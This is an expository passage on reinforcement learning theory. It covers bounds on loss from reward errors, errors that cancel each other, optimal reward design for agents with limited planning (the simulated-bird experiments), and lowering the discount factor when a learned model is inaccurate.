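An agent with a reward error of ε loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), so an agent that loses L must have a reward error of at least L(1 − γ)/2. At step 105 the loss is 20 and 1 − γ is 0.05, so the reward error must be at least 20 × 0.05/2 = 0.5. An error of exactly 0.5 is enough. If the agent thinks that both actions give a reward of 0.5 from step 105 onwards, when they really give 1 and 0, it has no reason to avoid the worse one.

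In this description, the agent has not deteriorated, because its reward function was wrong by half the scale from the beginning, but only for steps it had not yet reached. The behaviour is the same in both descriptions, but the error is 0.1 out of a possible 20 in one and 0.5 out of a possible 1 in the other. A guarantee for agents with small reward errors therefore does not apply to this agent.

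A similar point applies to a construction in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026). A program repeatedly proposes a replacement for itself, and an exact test accepts the replacement only if it solves more tasks within a time limit. Over the whole run, the number of tasks solved within the limit rises from 0 to k, while the number the program would solve with unlimited time falls from 2k to k. But the two scores already differ by 2k for the first program, so the error in the goal is large from the start, and a fall of k is well within what Lemma 8 allows.

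There is still little evidence from real systems. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different written values, such as openness or conservation, and let some agents revise theirs. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores was three times as large when the values were fixed as when agents could revise them. The revised statements also became longer and more specific to the task. This suggests that working on the task made the agents' stated values more alike. However, the experiment compared task scores and did not measure how far the agents drifted from what someone wanted.

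### Two errors that cancel

An agent can also behave correctly because its two errors offset each other. If the doubtful agent in the prize example also receives a bonus of 0.12 for waiting, it values waiting at 0.96 + 0.12 = 1.08, which is the correct value.

Correcting only one of the errors can then make the agent's choices worse. If the immediate prize rises to 1.1, the agent rightly takes it, since waiting is worth 1.08. But if the agent learns that the later prize is certain while keeping its own bonus, it values waiting at 1.2 and turns down the 1.1.

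Impatience can cancel optimism in the same way. Suppose an agent can take 1 now or wait for a prize of 1.4 that arrives with probability 2/3. With the correct discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2/3 × 1.4 = 0.84, so the agent should take the 1. If it puts the probability at 8/9, it values waiting at 1.12 and wrongly waits. If it also used a discount factor of 0.675, it would value waiting at 0.84 again, because 0.675 × 8/9 = 0.9 × 2/3, and would take the 1.

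### Designing a reward for a limited agent

Designers can use such offsets deliberately. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, for example, makes up for a shorter horizon by adding an estimate of future value to the reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued more generally that if an agent can't plan well, its designer should often give it a goal different from the designer's own.

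Sorg and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. But a bird that plans only a few steps ahead may see no worm within reach, and so have no reason to prefer one direction to another. They therefore added a second term to its reward, a bonus for actions it had not taken recently in its current position. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best weights on the two terms.

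The adjusted reward did at least as well as the designer's own at every depth. In some cases, it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird acts at random, or at depth 8 and above, where the bird can always plan as far as the worm.

In later experiments the bird could plan far ahead but had a faulty model of its world. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

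| What the bird gets wrong | Designer's reward | Best adjusted reward | Bird without this weakness, or that avoids the trouble spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see distant worms, but plans as if it saw everything | 0.000009 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| Cannot tell two squares in a dark room apart | 0.014 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Misunderstands how a fan's wind depends on the worm's position | 0.034 | 0.081 | 0.083 |

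In the first of these worlds, the designer's reward did far worse than acting at random, which earned 0.006. The best reward there weighted eating at only 0.15 and doing something new at 0.99. Anyone who inferred the designer's goal from this reward would conclude the designer cared mostly about novelty. In the other two worlds, the best reward penalised the bird for visiting places where its predictions tended to fail, so the bird walked round them.

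Finding these rewards took a lot of computation, because it required many simulations of the same agent in the same world. But the rewards did transfer to some extent. With the reward tuned for the dark room, the agent earned 0.078 in the windy world, more than twice as much as with the designer's reward.

An agent can also adjust its reward as it goes along. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that changes the reward in whichever direction improves the designer's results. They proved that the right reward can make up for an arbitrarily bad model, by the same construction that lets an exponential agent imitate any table of action values. But that reward can be hard to find. When they gave the bird a map with the walls between the corridors missing, it eventually ate as many worms as possible, but took more than ten times as long to learn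 as it did with a correct model. Birds that planned further ahead with the false map learned even more slowly, and the bird that ignored the map learned fastest.

The best reward also depends on how long the agent has to learn. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 to the designer, or learn the harder skill of using them to catch fish, worth 1. The best reward led the agent to eat worms when it had up to 25,000 steps, and to fish when it had 26,000 or more. Potential shaping sometimes can't provide the best reward, because it keeps the designer's optimal policy and a limited agent may do better by aiming at a different one.

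Sorg compares this with Samuelson and Swinkels's argument about evolution. People often stay afraid of a snake after someone has told them it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal, so a general fear of snakes may have protected them better than a preference for survival combined with poor judgement.

### Lowering the discount factor when the model is inaccurate

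As mentioned earlier, a lower discount factor can also offset errors in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on the loss with two parts that pull in opposite directions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − p the loss is at most

(γ* − γ)/((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2/(1 − γ)²) √(ln(2mN/p)/(2n)).

Here γ* is the correct discount factor and γ is the one used for planning. The agent has tried each of the m combinations of state and action n times, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some belief. The first part is the loss from impatience, which disappears when γ = γ*. The second is the loss from the inaccurate model. It falls as the agent collects data and rises with γ, both because errors accumulate over a longer horizon and because N grows. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based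 Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that N seems to grow gradually, which makes γ a practical way to control it.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a correct discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets containing 5 short sequences of random actions, and 1,000 each containing 10, 20 and 50. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65 even with 50 sequences. The bound is much too loose to predict this. At γ = 0.5, its first part alone is 98, where the largest possible loss is 100, while the actual losses were only a few units.

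In practice, nobody can choose the discount factor γ by comparing policies with the true optimum, because the optimum is unknown. Jiang and colleagues therefore split the data into three parts, planned with two of them at various values of γ, and scored each policy on a model built from the third. Choosing γ this way did nearly as well as the best fixed value at every data size.

A similar pattern appeared in a planner that had the rules of its task but could only sample possible futures. With few samples, planning beyond a certain depth made its results worse. The best depth increased with the number of samples.

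The link between impatience and belief helps to explain the benefit. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that planning with a lower discount factor γ_l is like planning with the correct γ after adding imaginary data in which every next state is equally common. With γ = 0.99, γ_l = 0.9, ten states and 50 real observations of an action, the agent in effect adds half an observation of each next state, or five in all. This pulls extreme estimates from small samples towards the average. The match is exact only if the agent has tried the action equally often in every state.

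But the number of imaginary observations grows in proportion to the real ones, so their influence never fades. A designer who wants it to fade has to raise the discount factor as data comes in. *POMRL* (2022) likewise found that the best planning discount factor rises when the agent has more data or better prior knowledge of the transitions.

Tětek and colleagues bound the loss of an agent with several errors by adding the separate bounds, and remark that lowering the discount factor can also reduce this sum. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.95. If the belief error is 0.01, lowering the discount factor to 0.94 raises the sum from 6.4 to 7.0. But if the belief error is 0.05, the sum starts at 19.5, close to the largest possible loss, and lowering the discount factor to 0.89 reduces it to 14.7.

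The second figure is slightly too low because the sum calculates the loss from the false belief with the agent's own discount factor, while the total loss discounts later rewards by the correct one. With the correct factor throughout, the guarantee at γ = 0.89 is about 16.0, which is still better than 19.5, so the remark holds.

Later work examined when a short horizon is safe. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss when the model is accurate. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extended the analysis to approximate models. The horizon can also vary by state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) had an agent learn how quickly its model's errors build up around each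 state and plan less far ahead where they build up fast. It learned good policies more efficiently than agents that relied on a model everywhere or not at all.

A model's accuracy at predicting the next step may be a poor guide to how far ahead it can plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of a model that predicts the effects of actions in a simulated two-room task. The least accurate version was by far the best at reaching distant goals. Its less certain predictions may have led to more moderate actions, but that version also used a different number of past observations, and three versions are too few to separate these explanations.

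A lower discount factor (γ) can also remove the reason to gather information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an ordinary planner with one that is also rewarded for reducing its uncertainty. In two tasks that required several observations before acting, the second planner's success rate at γ = 0.99 was higher by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other. At γ = 0.9, both planners stopped observing too early and behaved identically.
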